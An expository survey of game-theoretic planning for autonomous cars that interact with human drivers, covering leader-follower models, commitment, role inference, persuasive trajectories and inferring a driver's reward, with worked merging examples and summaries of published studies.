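In game theory, the order of play depends on what players know when they choose. A driver who has to choose without knowing the robot's choice is in effect moving at the same time as the robot, even if the robot started first. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020) describes one traffic game in which the human driver knows exactly which action the autonomous car has taken, and another in which the players lack that knowledge and the game reduces to simultaneous play.

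A real driver is somewhere in between, able to see the robot's position and speed but not the steering it has planned for two seconds from now. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) calls the assumption that drivers can observe or exactly predict the plan "hardly realistic for anything other than very short planning horizons". Sadigh, Sastry and Dragan, who had built the original planner, co-wrote the paper.

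A driver who cannot see a robot's plan may still infer it from the robot's past behavior. In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023) studied a leader that repeatedly chooses actions at random with the same probabilities, while the follower estimates those probabilities from past actions. They call how much worse the leader does than if the follower knew the probabilities the inferability gap. They proved an upper limit on this gap that depends on the number of interactions and on how random the leader's strategy is.

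Randomness can hurt a leader when the follower has to infer its strategy. In the game of Up, Down, Left and Right, a leader that plays Up 49 per cent of the time earns 2.49 on average if the follower knows the odds and plays Right. If the follower has instead seen a single draw and expects the same again, it plays Left after Up, and the leader earns 0.49 on average. After Down it plays Right, and the leader earns 2.49. The overall average is 1.51. A leader that always plays Down earns 2, because one observation reveals its strategy. Karabag and colleagues therefore favour strategies with less randomness.

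### A plan that the robot can drop

Even if the driver could read the robot's plan, they would have little reason to treat it as fixed, because the robot replans after every step.

In the merging example with θ = 1, the robot plans to move fully into the lane, *r* = 1, and predicts that the driver will give way by *b* = 0.5. If the driver does so and the robot then replans with *b* fixed at 0.5, its reward is 2*r* − 4(*r* − 0.5)², which is highest at *r* = 0.75. The robot's reward therefore rises from 1 to 1.25 if the driver gives way in expectation of the full move and the robot then moves only three quarters of the way.

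A driver who has met such cars before will expect 0.75 and give way by only 0.375. The robot's best move is then 0.625, since it always prefers to be a quarter of a lane further in than the driver has made room for. The two keep adjusting to each other until they settle at *r* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.25. Neither would then gain by changing alone, so this is the Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and without commitment the robot loses the whole advantage of moving first.

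*Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Khan and Fridovich-Keil, 2023) distinguishes open-loop games, in which the players observe only the starting state, from feedback games, in which they observe the state at every step and adjust. The nested optimisation is an open-loop game. A robot that replans acts as if it were in a feedback game, where it can commit to no more than its current action.

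### What each order of play is worth

Human drivers also try to change what other cars do. Fisac and colleagues describe a driver who is about to pass a truck when another car tries to squeeze through the gap ahead. Braking would make room for the other car, while accelerating might close the gap soon enough to make its driver give up. A driver who accelerates for that reason is trying to act as the leader in the game.

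The merging example gives a result for each combination of roles. If the driver leads, the robot responds to any *b* with *r* = *b* + 0.25. The uncovered intrusion is then 0.25 whatever the driver does, so the driver gains nothing by giving way and does best with *b* = 0. The last two rows cover mismatches, in which each player acts on a wrong assumption about the other.

| Order of play | Robot's move *r* | Driver's response *b* | Robot's reward | Driver's reward |
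|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot leads | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Both choose at once | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.125 |
| Driver leads | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.0625 |
| Both act as leaders | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Both act as followers | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.3125 |

Both players do better by leading than by following, so each has a reason to claim the role. If both claim it, the robot moves fully into a lane where the driver has made no room, and both get their worst result in the table. If both defer, the driver makes room that the robot does not use. (The reward functions charge for unused room as they do for missing room.)

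Fisac and colleagues object that treating the human as a pure follower can make the car undesirably aggressive. In the table, the robot that leads goes twice as far into the lane as it would in simultaneous play. If the driver expects simultaneous play and gives way by only 0.25, that robot earns −0.25, whereas moving halfway into the lane would have earned it 0.75. They also point out that the leader model reverses the roles in older planners, which treated other cars as moving obstacles. A robot that predicts *b* = 0 and takes a quarter of the lane acts as the follower of a driver who leads.

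The two mistakes do not cost the same. Wrongly treating a leading driver as a follower lowers the robot's reward from 0.25 to −2, a loss of 2.25. Wrongly treating a following driver as a leader lowers it from 1 to 0.44, a loss of 0.56. If the robot thinks the driver will follow with probability *p* and will otherwise give no room, its expected reward is 2*r* − (4 − 3*p*)*r*², and its best move is

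$$r=\frac{1}{4-3p}.$$

The robot's move is 0.77 at *p* = 0.9 and 0.4 at *p* = 0.5. A one-in-ten chance that the driver refuses to follow therefore reduces the move by almost a quarter.

### A planner that expects influence in both directions

Fisac and colleagues' alternative splits planning into two levels. The upper level plans five seconds ahead in half-second steps, solving a game in which both players observe the state at each step and adjust. The lower level plans half a second of detailed steering and acceleration in steps of a tenth of a second.

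The robot still leads within each half-second step of the upper game, since the driver chooses after seeing the robot's current action. What changes is how the modelled driver values the future:

$$Q_H^{k}(s,a_R,a_H)=r_H(s,a_R,a_H)+\mathbb{E}\big[Q_H^{k+1}(s',\pi_R^{*}(s'),a_H')\big]$$

Here $Q_H^k$ is the total reward the driver expects from step *k* onwards, $r_H$ is the reward for the current step, and $a_R$ and $a_H$ are the two players' actions. The next state, $s'$, depends on both actions. There the robot will take its best action, $\pi_R^{*}(s')$, and the driver will take $a_H'$. Because $a_H$ affects $s'$, which affects the robot's next action, the driver can choose $a_H$ partly to influence what the robot does next. The single nested optimisation has no term for this influence. The driver is also noisily rational, so the robot plans for a range of reactions instead of only the most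 likely one.

The algorithm solves this game by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step. At each step it checks every combination of state, robot action and human action on a grid, so it can find a firm manoeuvre that a planner making small improvements would miss. This search takes a lot of computation. The full state of two cars has eight dimensions, so the upper level uses simplified motion and, on a straight road, replaces the cars' positions along the lane with the distance between them. Fisac and colleagues computed the solution in advance and limited the method to two vehicles, because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

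The result is a table that gives the long-term value $V_R$ of each simplified state to the robot. The lower level adds this value to the end of its short plan:

$$R_R=\sum_{t=0}^{M} r_R(x^t,u_R^t,u_H^t)+V_R\big(g(x^M)\big),$$

where *x* is the detailed state, *g* converts it to a simplified one and *M* is the last step of the short plan. The lower level still uses the nested optimisation, with the driver as follower, but only for half a second. After that, the value comes from a game in which influence runs both ways.

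Fisac and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated two-lane highway, where the robot car came up behind a slower human-driven car in the left lane. The robot's reward function favoured driving in the left lane, slightly faster than the human and in front. The planner's upper level gave a high value to the area directly behind the human, where the robot could pressure the human to move over. If the human stayed in the left lane, the robot changed lanes and overtook on the right. Fisac and colleagues report that the robot drove more safely and effectively than with the short-horizon planner alone.

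The robot in this test still starts by closing in on the car ahead, which many drivers would call tailgating. Fisac and colleagues say that how aggressive the robot is depends on the objective its designers give it, so solving a better game does not by itself make it polite. The advantage of the longer game is that the robot's plan accounts for the case where pressure fails. The tests show this advantage only in simulation, and the upper game still requires a driver to see and answer each half-second action within the same step, whereas the Delft drivers who turned took about 0.6 seconds to decide.

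### Inferring who leads

A robot can try to infer who leads and who follows instead of fixing the roles in advance. Behaviour that looks dominant is a poor guide to who leads. Khan and Fridovich-Keil describe a driver who tailgates the car in front. The driver in front may speed up or yield out of caution, or may slow down, knowing that the tailgater will not risk a crash. Either driver could be the leader, depending on how much risk and discomfort each will tolerate.

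The Stackelberg Leadership Filter estimates the probability that each of two cars is leading. It solves a leader-follower game for each possibility, compares the predicted movements with the observed ones, and shifts probability towards the leader whose game fits better. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the probability moved from the car in front to the car that passed it, which matches ordinary expectations about right of way. In a game where the researchers knew the true leader, the filter first gave the wrong player the higher probability. It then identified the right one, but became uncertain again when noise swamped the players' movements. Because the filter allows only two possibilities, it splits the probability between two leaders even when the drivers are really choosing at the same time.

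Li, Kwon and Sadigh (2021) had earlier studied how to infer roles in groups, in *Influencing Leading and Following in Human-Robot Teams*. In their game, players move around a screen and capture a target by converging on it, and they have to agree on the target without talking. Each player follows either a target or another player. Li and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated three-player games to estimate, from two players' movements, the probability that one is following the other. They then combined the most probable links into a graph of the whole team, leaving out any that would form a cycle. The graph identified the right leader 63 per cent of the time in games between three people, compared with 29 per cent for guessing. With five simulated players, it was right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for guessing.

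For each possible action, the robot predicts what the graph will look like a few steps later if everyone else keeps moving at their current velocity, and it picks the action that most strengthens the link it wants. When the robot tried to make a simulated person follow it, the average probability that the person was following reached 73 per cent, against 26 per cent for a robot that moved at random. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the probability comes from the same graph model whose score the robot was trying to raise.

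Results on the task itself are a better test. In one version, only the robot knew which target was worth most, and it had to get the team to capture that target. With four players and two targets, the best strategy based on the graph succeeded in 59 of 100 games, and a robot that went to the right target and waited succeeded in 60. With five targets the counts were 27 and 24, and 100 games are too few to show which strategy is better from a difference that small. Li and colleagues say the simple strategy does well because going straight to a target already shows the others where the robot is heading. It is also a visible commitment and requires no estimate of who leads whom. The teammates in these tests were simulated, and the robot could move five times as far per step as they could.

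### Persuading a driver to change role

A robot facing a driver who acts as leader can yield or try to persuade the driver to follow. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) presents a planner for the second option. In its model, a follower does not need to see the leader's plan. It chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome over everything the leader might do, which usually means yielding. A leader assumes that the other driver will behave this way and goes ahead. The model does not require one driver to lead and the other to follow, so both can act as leaders.

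The modelled human driver watches the robot, forms a belief about its role and tends to take the opposite one. The robot has its own belief about the driver's role and plans in two stages. It assumes that the driver's role stays the same during the first stage, then predicts how its own movements will have changed the driver's belief and how likely the driver is to have switched roles. The robot can therefore approach the junction in a way that makes the driver more likely to think the robot is going first. A safety rule allows at most a 2 per cent predicted probability that the two come too close.

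He et al. ran 1,000 simulated crossings for each condition. The table shows how often the robot reached the junction first. "Willingness" is the probability that the driver switches to the opposite role when the robot's behaviour calls for it.

| Robot's planner | Driver's willingness | Robot's estimate of it | Driver starts as leader | Driver starts as follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role model without persuasion | 1.00 | – | 0% | 97.9% |
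| Persuasive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% | 96.4% |
| Persuasive | 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| Persuasive | 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% | 96.4% |
| Persuasive | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% | 38.9% |
| Persuasive | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0% | 1.2% |

When the driver starts as leader, persuasion turns a certain loss into a likely win for the robot. Overestimating the driver's willingness makes little difference, but a slight underestimate ends the effect. He and colleagues trace the sudden drop between estimates of 0.98 and 0.95 to the 2 per cent safety limit. At 0.95, the robot calculates up to a 5 per cent chance that the driver will keep coming, which is above that limit. At 0.70, it nearly always waits, even for a driver who meant to yield from the start. Without persuasion, it would have gone ahead of that driver 97.9 per cent of the time.

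No run broke the safety limit. But the simulated driver obeys the same role model that the robot uses to predict it, and differs only in willingness. The results show that the planner can exploit such a driver if one exists. He and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. (Other researchers have simulated people who switch roles over many encounters with the same robot.)

Recent hardware experiments have not reached this stage. Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, tested game-based controllers on one-tenth-scale cars at a crossing, but still set each car as leader or follower by hand, with an input of 0 or 1. With one leader and one follower, the leader went and the follower yielded. Two leaders collided, and two followers both stopped. Two cars that chose simultaneously from equal starting positions also stopped,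 and stayed stopped.

In a computer simulation of the same case, one of the two leaders had yielded. Kataria and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the physical cars' estimates of position and speed. But they also report that the simulated cars' centres came within 2.3 centimetres of each other. Cars of that scale are tens of centimetres long, so unless the figure is a misprint, the simulated cars would have collided too. A leader still yielded when the other car kept a constant speed and ignored the game, because the leader's penalty for a likely collision was high enough.

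If all the vehicles take instructions from one authority, it can prevent such conflicts by choosing the order of play. *Who Plays First?* (2024) presents an algorithm that finds the order with the best total result for a group of robots, and tests it on air traffic control, drone formations and delivery trucks. In the merging example, the total reward is 0.5 if the robot leads and 0.19 if the driver does, so by this standard the robot should lead, although that is worse for the driver. Ordinary drivers don't take instructions from such a system. Right-of-way rules can set the order on the road, but only where they settle who goes first and both drivers know it.

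### When the leader model is a fair approximation

The leader model is most plausible over a fraction of a second, because the driver can see most of what the robot is about to do and neither has time for a second move. This is why Fisac and colleagues could keep the model in their lower level. But a merge takes several seconds, so the model is least reliable over the period in which influence matters most. A planner can reduce the risk by checking its predictions against what the driver does and widening its safety margins when the predictions fail.

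Over longer periods, the model depends on how hard it is for the robot to back out. Suppose the robot in the merging example has moved fully into the lane, and pulling back costs it *c* for each unit of distance. With the driver giving way by 0.5, the robot initially gains 2 per unit by retreating, so it stays if *c* is at least 2. For smaller costs, the two settle at

$$r=\frac{2+c}{4},\qquad b=\frac{r}{2}.$$

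With *c* = 0 this is the simultaneous result, *r* = 0.5. With *c* = 1 the robot keeps three quarters of the lane, and with *c* = 2 it gets the full leader's outcome. The driver must also be able to see that the robot would lose a lot by retreating. A car that has drifted towards the lane marking loses almost nothing by steering back, so the driver behind has little reason to brake for it. If the car is already halfway into the gap and another vehicle has closed up in the lane it came from, the driver can see that the car has nowhere else to go.

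## What the robot must know about the human's reward

A driver who sees that the robot has nowhere else to go may still brake hard or barely at all, and the robot has to predict which before it commits. In the nested optimisation, the robot derives this prediction from the driver's reward function. Sagheb and colleagues note that game-based methods assume the robot either knows this function or can learn it from earlier data. Dragan, whose own planner relied on this assumption, writes that it is "simply not true" that robots will start out with a perfect model of each person they meet.

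### Responses to actions that nobody has seen

A leader compares actions before choosing one, so it needs to know how the follower would respond to each action it considers, including those it rejects. If the leader in the game of Up, Down, Left and Right has always played Up, it has only seen the follower play Left. That fits both a follower who would answer Down with Right and one who always plays Left. Committing to Down would give the leader 2 against the first follower and 0 against the second, so the leader can't tell from past play which payoff it would get.

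A planner that improves its plan in small steps also needs to know how the human's response changes with the plan. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, showed how much this matters in a simulated merge. They used recordings of a simulated driver alone on the road to train two models, a reward function that included a feature for avoiding other cars and a neural network that predicted the driver's actions directly. The two made very similar predictions, but the network's predictions hardly changed when the robot's plan did. The robot with the network therefore let the driver pass and merged behind, while the robot with the reward function merged in front.

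More data did not fix the network, because the extra recordings showed the driver reacting mildly to a robot that drove nearby at constant speed, and the merge depended on a strong reaction. Letting the robot collect its own data did not help either. A robot that predicts it will have no influence on the driver never tries the merge, so it never records how the driver would respond. The network caught up only when the researchers added recordings of a robot that already had the best plan.

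This is a good argument for modelling a driver's reward instead of fitting the responses directly, since a dislike of collisions carries over to situations outside the data. But the simulated driver had a reward function of the assumed form. Swamy and colleagues concede that the reward model might have got stuck too if it had started from other weights and its data had contained no examples of influence.

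### Different rewards, same response

The leader doesn't need to know any part of the follower's reward that depends only on the leader's action. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, prove that adding any such term to the follower's reward leaves the follower's responses unchanged, and therefore the leader's best strategy too. In the merging example, suppose we subtract 5*r*² from the driver's reward, so that the driver hates being cut in on. Braking can't undo the intrusion, so the driver's best response is still θ*r*/(1 + θ) and the robot's plan stays the same, but the driver's loss from a full merge at θ = 1 rises from 0.5 to 5.5. Nobody could infer this extra loss from the driver's responses.

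Behaviour over many time steps leaves more room. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that explains a noisily rational person's behaviour. Without its time index, it is

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+\nu(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')].$$

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the person takes action *a* in state *s*, γ is the weight on future rewards, and *s*′ is the next state. The function ν assigns a number to each state, and any choice of ν gives a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that this leaves one free number for each state, however precisely an observer knows the behaviour.

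*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that such ambiguity is often harmless, because all the candidate reward functions may lead to the same decision. A robot that tries something new can't rely on this. The expectation in the formula is over next states in the recorded environment, which for the driver includes the robot. Once the robot changes its behaviour, reward functions that made the same predictions before can predict different responses.

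Suppose that in the recordings every car that touched the lane marking went on to merge, and drivers braked when they saw a car touch it. Either a penalty for small gaps or a reward for braking whenever a car touches the marking would explain the braking. If a robot then touches the marking and visibly stays there, the predicted driver carries on under the gap penalty but slows down under the braking reward.

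*Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026) bounds this kind of error for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where the players reach a Nash equilibrium and nobody leads. The loss from reusing recovered costs grows at most in proportion to the change in dynamics and the error in the costs. The bound does not cover games with constraints, such as a minimum distance between cars. Constraints also add ambiguity, because a driver may turn sharply to follow a preferred path or to avoid a crash.

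Ordinary driving also contains few large intrusions. Suppose the recordings cover moves of up to a quarter of the lane, and drivers always gave way by half of the move. A driver with θ = 1 fits these recordings perfectly, but so does a driver with a lorry close behind, who gives way by half until *b* reaches 0.125 and then brakes no further. If the robot moves in fully, it earns 1 with the first driver and −1.06 with the second.

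The robot also estimates θ poorly from small moves. In this example θ equals *b*/(*r* − *b*). At *r* = 0.25, an error of 0.05 either way in measuring *b* = 0.125 gives estimates of θ from 0.43 to 2.33. At *r* = 1, the same error around *b* = 0.5 gives estimates from 0.82 to 1.22. A robot that stays in its own lane learns nothing about θ, because a driver who responds perfectly does not give way at all, whatever θ is. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) rules out such cases by assuming that different parameters produce different response probabilities for every action the leader can take.

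A close fit to the recordings also does not show that the driver is playing the game at all. In *Trustworthiness of Optimality Condition Violation in Inverse Dynamic Game Methods*, Karg, Kienzle and colleagues (2024) analysed a method that picks the cost functions under which the recorded movements come closest to satisfying the conditions for optimality. They concluded that the method cannot validate a game model of a person when it is unknown how that person really chooses.

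### Where the reward comes from

Some designers specify the human's reward by hand. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* illustrates a merge with made-up payoffs for one of the two cars. Yielding earns that car 2 if the other merges early and 5 if it merges late, while accelerating earns 1 and 3 in the same cases. Yielding is better in both cases, so a robot that attributed these payoffs to a human driver would conclude, from the chosen numbers alone, that it can always merge early.

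A driving reward is hard to write even for one's own car. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found near-universal flaws. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) learned a planner's reward from human demonstrations, and it outperformed manual tuning by experts. Both papers concern the car's own reward, and a designer has less information for predicting a stranger in the next lane.

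Drivers on real roads aren't shown a score, but researchers can show one to participants in an experiment and set the human's reward equal to it, as Sagheb and colleagues did in their driving studies. The researchers then know the scoring rule exactly, though a participant may still care about things that earn no points, such as not being pushed around by a machine.

The weights in the human's reward usually come from recordings made in advance, though people can also state their preferences, as Sadigh notes. The weights miss any motive that has no feature, and a single set for everybody describes an average driver who may not exist. Suppose half the drivers have θ = 0.25 and give way by 0.2*r*, while the other half have θ = 4 and give way by 0.8*r*. The average response is 0.5*r*, the same as that of a driver with θ = 1. The same person may also drive differently when late for work or with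 a child in the back.

A robot that knows a driver's exact reward function can still mispredict the driver's response, because a distracted driver who hasn't seen the robot may not brake. In one of Sadigh's examples, the car gives up the merge when it senses that the driver is distracted. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* treats both attention and driving style as unknown parameters that the robot estimates while driving.

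### What a wrong reward costs in the merging example

Suppose the robot has learned θ = 1 from that mixed population and meets a driver with θ = 0.25. It moves fully into the lane and predicts that the driver will give way by 0.5, but the driver gives way by only 0.2. The table compares this robot with two others that meet the same driver.

| What the robot assumes | Robot's move *r* | Driver's response *b* | Expected reward | Actual reward |
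|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.56 |
| θ = 0.25 (correct) | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| No reaction | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

A robot that confidently tries to influence the human using the wrong reward does worse than one that doesn't try, and worse than one that stays out of the lane, which earns zero. With this driver, a robot that knows the true reward earns only 0.05 more than one that ignores the driver's reaction, whereas a robot with the wrong estimate loses 0.95.

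Estimates below 1 can also do harm. A robot that plans for an estimate θ̂ of at most 1 chooses *r* = (1 + θ̂)²/4 and earns 2*r* − 2.56*r*² with this driver. Its reward falls below that of the robot that expects no reaction when θ̂ exceeds about 0.46, and becomes negative when θ̂ exceeds about 0.77.

The result depends on whether the robot underestimates or overestimates the driver's reaction. A robot that plans for θ = 0.25 and meets a driver with θ = 1 earns 0.63, which is less than the 1 it could have earned but more than the 0.44 it would have earned by expecting no reaction. A robot that overestimates the reaction tries to enter a gap that isn't there.

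The effect of a wrong estimate also depends on how heavily the robot's reward penalises a small gap. If the factor of 4 in that penalty were 1, all three robots would move fully into the lane and earn 1.36, so the wrong estimate would not lower the reward. Swamy and colleagues found the same thing in an earlier version of their work, where the robot came up behind a driver to make them move over. Most wrong predictions still had the driver moving over, so they led to the right plan. The researchers then designed a new task in which the predictions would matter.

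Averaged over the mixed population, a robot that plans for θ = 1 does better than one that expects no reaction. It earns −0.56 from half the drivers and 1.84 from the other half, an average of 0.64, while the robot that expects no reaction earns 0.42. A designer who looks only at the average would keep the wrong model, even though half the merges go badly. This is one reason to plan for the worst plausible driver.

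A leader can also have the right reward and the wrong idea of how reliably people act on it. Wu and colleagues give this example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row A** | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| **Row B** | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A perfectly rational follower always takes Option 2, so the leader plays Row B and expects a payoff of 1.1. But Wu and colleagues cite experiments with people in which the rationality parameter was 7.6 on this payoff scale. A follower with that parameter takes Option 1 about 32 per cent of the time, so the leader averages −30.8 from Row B and 32.5 from Row A. The payoffs in this example are deliberately extreme, but robots can also face extreme payoffs, such as when they risk a collision.

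Those mistakes also carry information about the follower's payoffs, because they happen more often when the follower's options are close in value. Wu and colleagues prove that a leader with *m* actions can recover every payoff difference that matters from how often the follower chooses each response to *m* suitably chosen mixed strategies. The leader must already know the rationality parameter and must observe enough responses to estimate those frequencies, but a car that meets a driver once observes only one.

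### What simulations have measured

Swamy and colleagues tested the same reward model against eight kinds of simulated driver that broke its assumptions. Some had blind spots or looked only one step ahead. Others disliked having a car in their blind spot, panicked when another car came close behind, or tried to stay in front of the robot. The robot still did well with the reward model, usually at least as well as it did with a neural network trained on the altered driver.

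Part of this robustness was luck. The robot merged in front of the aggressive driver because it wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down. The merge was a mistake over the few steps the robot planned ahead, but it helped over the whole drive. Several of the other changes made the driver slower, which left more room. The researchers warn that in other environments, a wrong model combined with short-sighted planning could lead to bad results.

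Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025), in *When the Correct Model Fails*, simulated a leader that tries to avoid a follower who might be tracking it, avoiding it or indifferent to it. They ran 1,000 games for each measure. On average, the leader came closest to the lowest cost with the correct model of the follower and had much higher costs with the wrong ones, but a wrong model sometimes gave a lower cost than the correct one. In one example, the leader's total cost was 1,494 with the correct model and 1,391 with a wrong one.

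The commitment problem is again the reason. The correct model's plan was the best over all five steps, but the leader replanned after three and never finished it. When the leader announced whole plans in advance, wrong models won more often as updates became more frequent. Update frequency made no difference when the leader used rules that react to the current state.

A wrong model of human rationality can also do damage one stage earlier, by distorting the reward that the robot learns. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study continuous actions such as steering. They prove that for any set of recordings, there is a possible human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The example is contrived, since this human deviates from the model at exactly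 the recorded actions.

Under a smoothness condition that excludes such cases, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Roughly, the condition requires that if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make it attractive again. In grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including tests with human demonstrations, Hong and colleagues found that small model errors did not produce large reward errors.

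However, assuming noisy rationality by default may be a large error. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference under the correct type of irrationality with inference that always assumed noisy rationality, in random decision problems and a driving environment. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than any difference between the types of irrationality did. In one of its examples, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without seeing a better one further off. An observer who assumes foresight concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. By the same reasoning, a driver who brakes late for lack of foresight would look like one who doesn't mind small gaps.

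### When replanning comes too late

The standard reply is that the robot replans many times a second and can correct a bad prediction before it causes harm. Dragan's puzzle study supports this, since teams finished faster when the robot kept updating its plan. But in that study a wrong prediction only wasted time, and the robot and the person had the same goal.

In the merging example, a robot that replans without revising θ stays at *r* = 1, because it again predicts that the driver will give way by 0.5, although the driver has given way by only 0.2. To leave *r* = 1, it must stop relying on that prediction. Suppose it instead treats whatever room the driver is currently giving as fixed, and can back out without penalty. The robot then retreats, the driver adjusts, and the two settle at *r* = 0.31 and *b* = 0.06. The robot earns 0.375, almost as much as if it had known θ from the start.

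Real evidence takes time to arrive. Drivers who turned in the Delft experiment took 0.6 seconds on average to decide. In that time, a robot that replans ten times a second would make about six plans before the driver showed any reaction, and a car moving sideways at one metre per second would cover 60 centimetres.

Retreating also carries a penalty. The smallest penalty that let the robot hold the whole lane against a driver with θ = 1 was 2 per unit of distance. With that penalty, the robot facing a driver with θ = 0.25 retreats to *r* = 0.625 and loses 0.75 by doing so. Its total reward is −0.5, compared with −0.56 if it had stayed put.

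## Learning the human's reward during the interaction

If a robot expects a driver to give way by 0.5 and the driver gives way by only 0.2, the robot can use the difference to revise its estimate of θ rather than just retreat. It will then predict the driver's next reaction better. It has to learn from one person, in a few seconds, during the manoeuvre. Some manoeuvres reveal much more about a driver than others, so the need to learn also affects which action the robot should choose.

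### Updating a belief about θ

The robot starts with a belief *p*(θ), which gives a probability to each value that θ might have. After seeing what the driver does, it applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each θ by the probability that a driver with that θ would have acted this way, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Dragan takes the second probability from noisy rationality, which gives

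$$p'(\theta)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,\frac{\exp\big(\beta R_H(s^0,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H;\theta)\big)}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here *Z*(θ) is the same exponential summed over every action the driver could have taken. The robot cannot leave it out, because it changes with θ. An action supports a value of θ only if it scores well under that θ compared with the driver's other possible actions.

In the merging example, the update has an exact form. Completing the square in the driver's reward gives

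$$R_H=-(1+\theta)\Big(b-\frac{\theta r}{1+\theta}\Big)^2-\frac{\theta r^2}{1+\theta}.$$

The last term does not depend on *b*, so it cancels against *Z*. If *b* can take any value, including negative ones for a driver who speeds up, the driver's response is normally distributed around the best response, with variance 1/(2β(1 + θ)).

Suppose β = 50, so a driver with θ = 1 typically deviates from the best response by about 0.07. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to θ = 1 and θ = 0.25. The last column of the table gives the robot's belief after the driver's response exactly matches the average response for θ = 1.

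| Robot's move *r* | Average response if θ = 1 | Average response if θ = 0.25 | Probability of θ = 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 56% |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 64% |
| 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 99.7% |

At *r* = 0 the belief hardly changes. Neither kind of driver gives way on average, and the only difference is that the behavior of a driver with θ = 1 varies slightly less.

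On the road, the robot has to update its estimate of the driver's reward before the driver has finished reacting. It can add up the probabilities of all the ways the driver's movement might continue or, as Dragan's group did, model the driver as planning only a short way ahead and treat each short stretch of driving as a complete choice. The driver's reward also has many weights, so the group sorted drivers into a few styles and kept a probability for each.

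A robot that repeats the update ten times a second multiplies ten probabilities every second. This is correct only if the driver's deviations are independent between steps, and they often are not. A driver who glances at a mirror for a second fails to react for ten consecutive steps. If the robot counts these as ten separate pieces of evidence, a single glance makes it confident about θ.

### What it is worth to know θ

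Suppose again that θ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.25, and that drivers respond perfectly. The robot earns 2*r* − *r*² from a driver with θ = 1 and 2*r* − 2.56*r*² from a driver with θ = 0.25, so its average reward is 2*r* − 1.78*r*². The best single move is *r* = 0.56, which earns 0.56 on average.

If the robot knew θ before choosing, it would move in fully with half the drivers and earn 1. With the other half it would choose *r* = 0.39 and earn 0.39. Its average reward would be 0.695, about 0.13 more than the 0.562 it earns without knowing θ. The robot should not give up more than that difference to learn θ.

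Information is useful to the robot only if it changes what the robot does. A driver with θ = 4 gives way by 0.8*r* and a driver with θ = 1 by 0.5*r*, so the robot could easily tell them apart after one full merge. But its best move is *r* = 1 with either driver, so it gains nothing by knowing which driver it has met.

### Probing a driver to see who brakes

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a planner that deliberately provokes informative reactions. They measure the robot's uncertainty by the entropy of its belief,

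$$H(p)=-\sum_{\theta}p(\theta)\log p(\theta),$$

which is zero when the robot is certain and highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. At each step the robot's reward is then

$$\underbrace{H(p_t)-H(p_{t+1})}_{\text{information gained}}+\lambda\, r_{\text{goal}},$$

where $r_{\text{goal}}$ is its ordinary reward for driving and λ is a weight that the researchers chose by experiment.

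To evaluate a plan, the robot predicts how each type of driver would best respond and calculates how much each response would change its belief about the driver's type. It then averages these changes, weighting each type by its current probability. A plan scores well if different types of driver would react to it differently. Because the information gained depends on the driver's reaction, the planner improves the plan using the derivative of the best response, as the original merging planner does.

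The hidden variable in the study was whether a driver was attentive or distracted. To model the attentive driver, the researchers learned a reward function from people driving in a simulator. They then manually lowered its weights on avoiding collisions to model the distracted driver, rather than using recordings of distracted people.

The planner produced a different probe in each of three scenarios:

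- On a highway, the robot nudged into the lane of the car beside it.
- With a car behind it in the same lane, it braked.
- At an intersection, it inched forward.

An attentive driver should react to each probe, while a distracted one may not. A robot without the information term stayed in its lane, drove straight on or waited, and both kinds of driver then behaved in much the same way.

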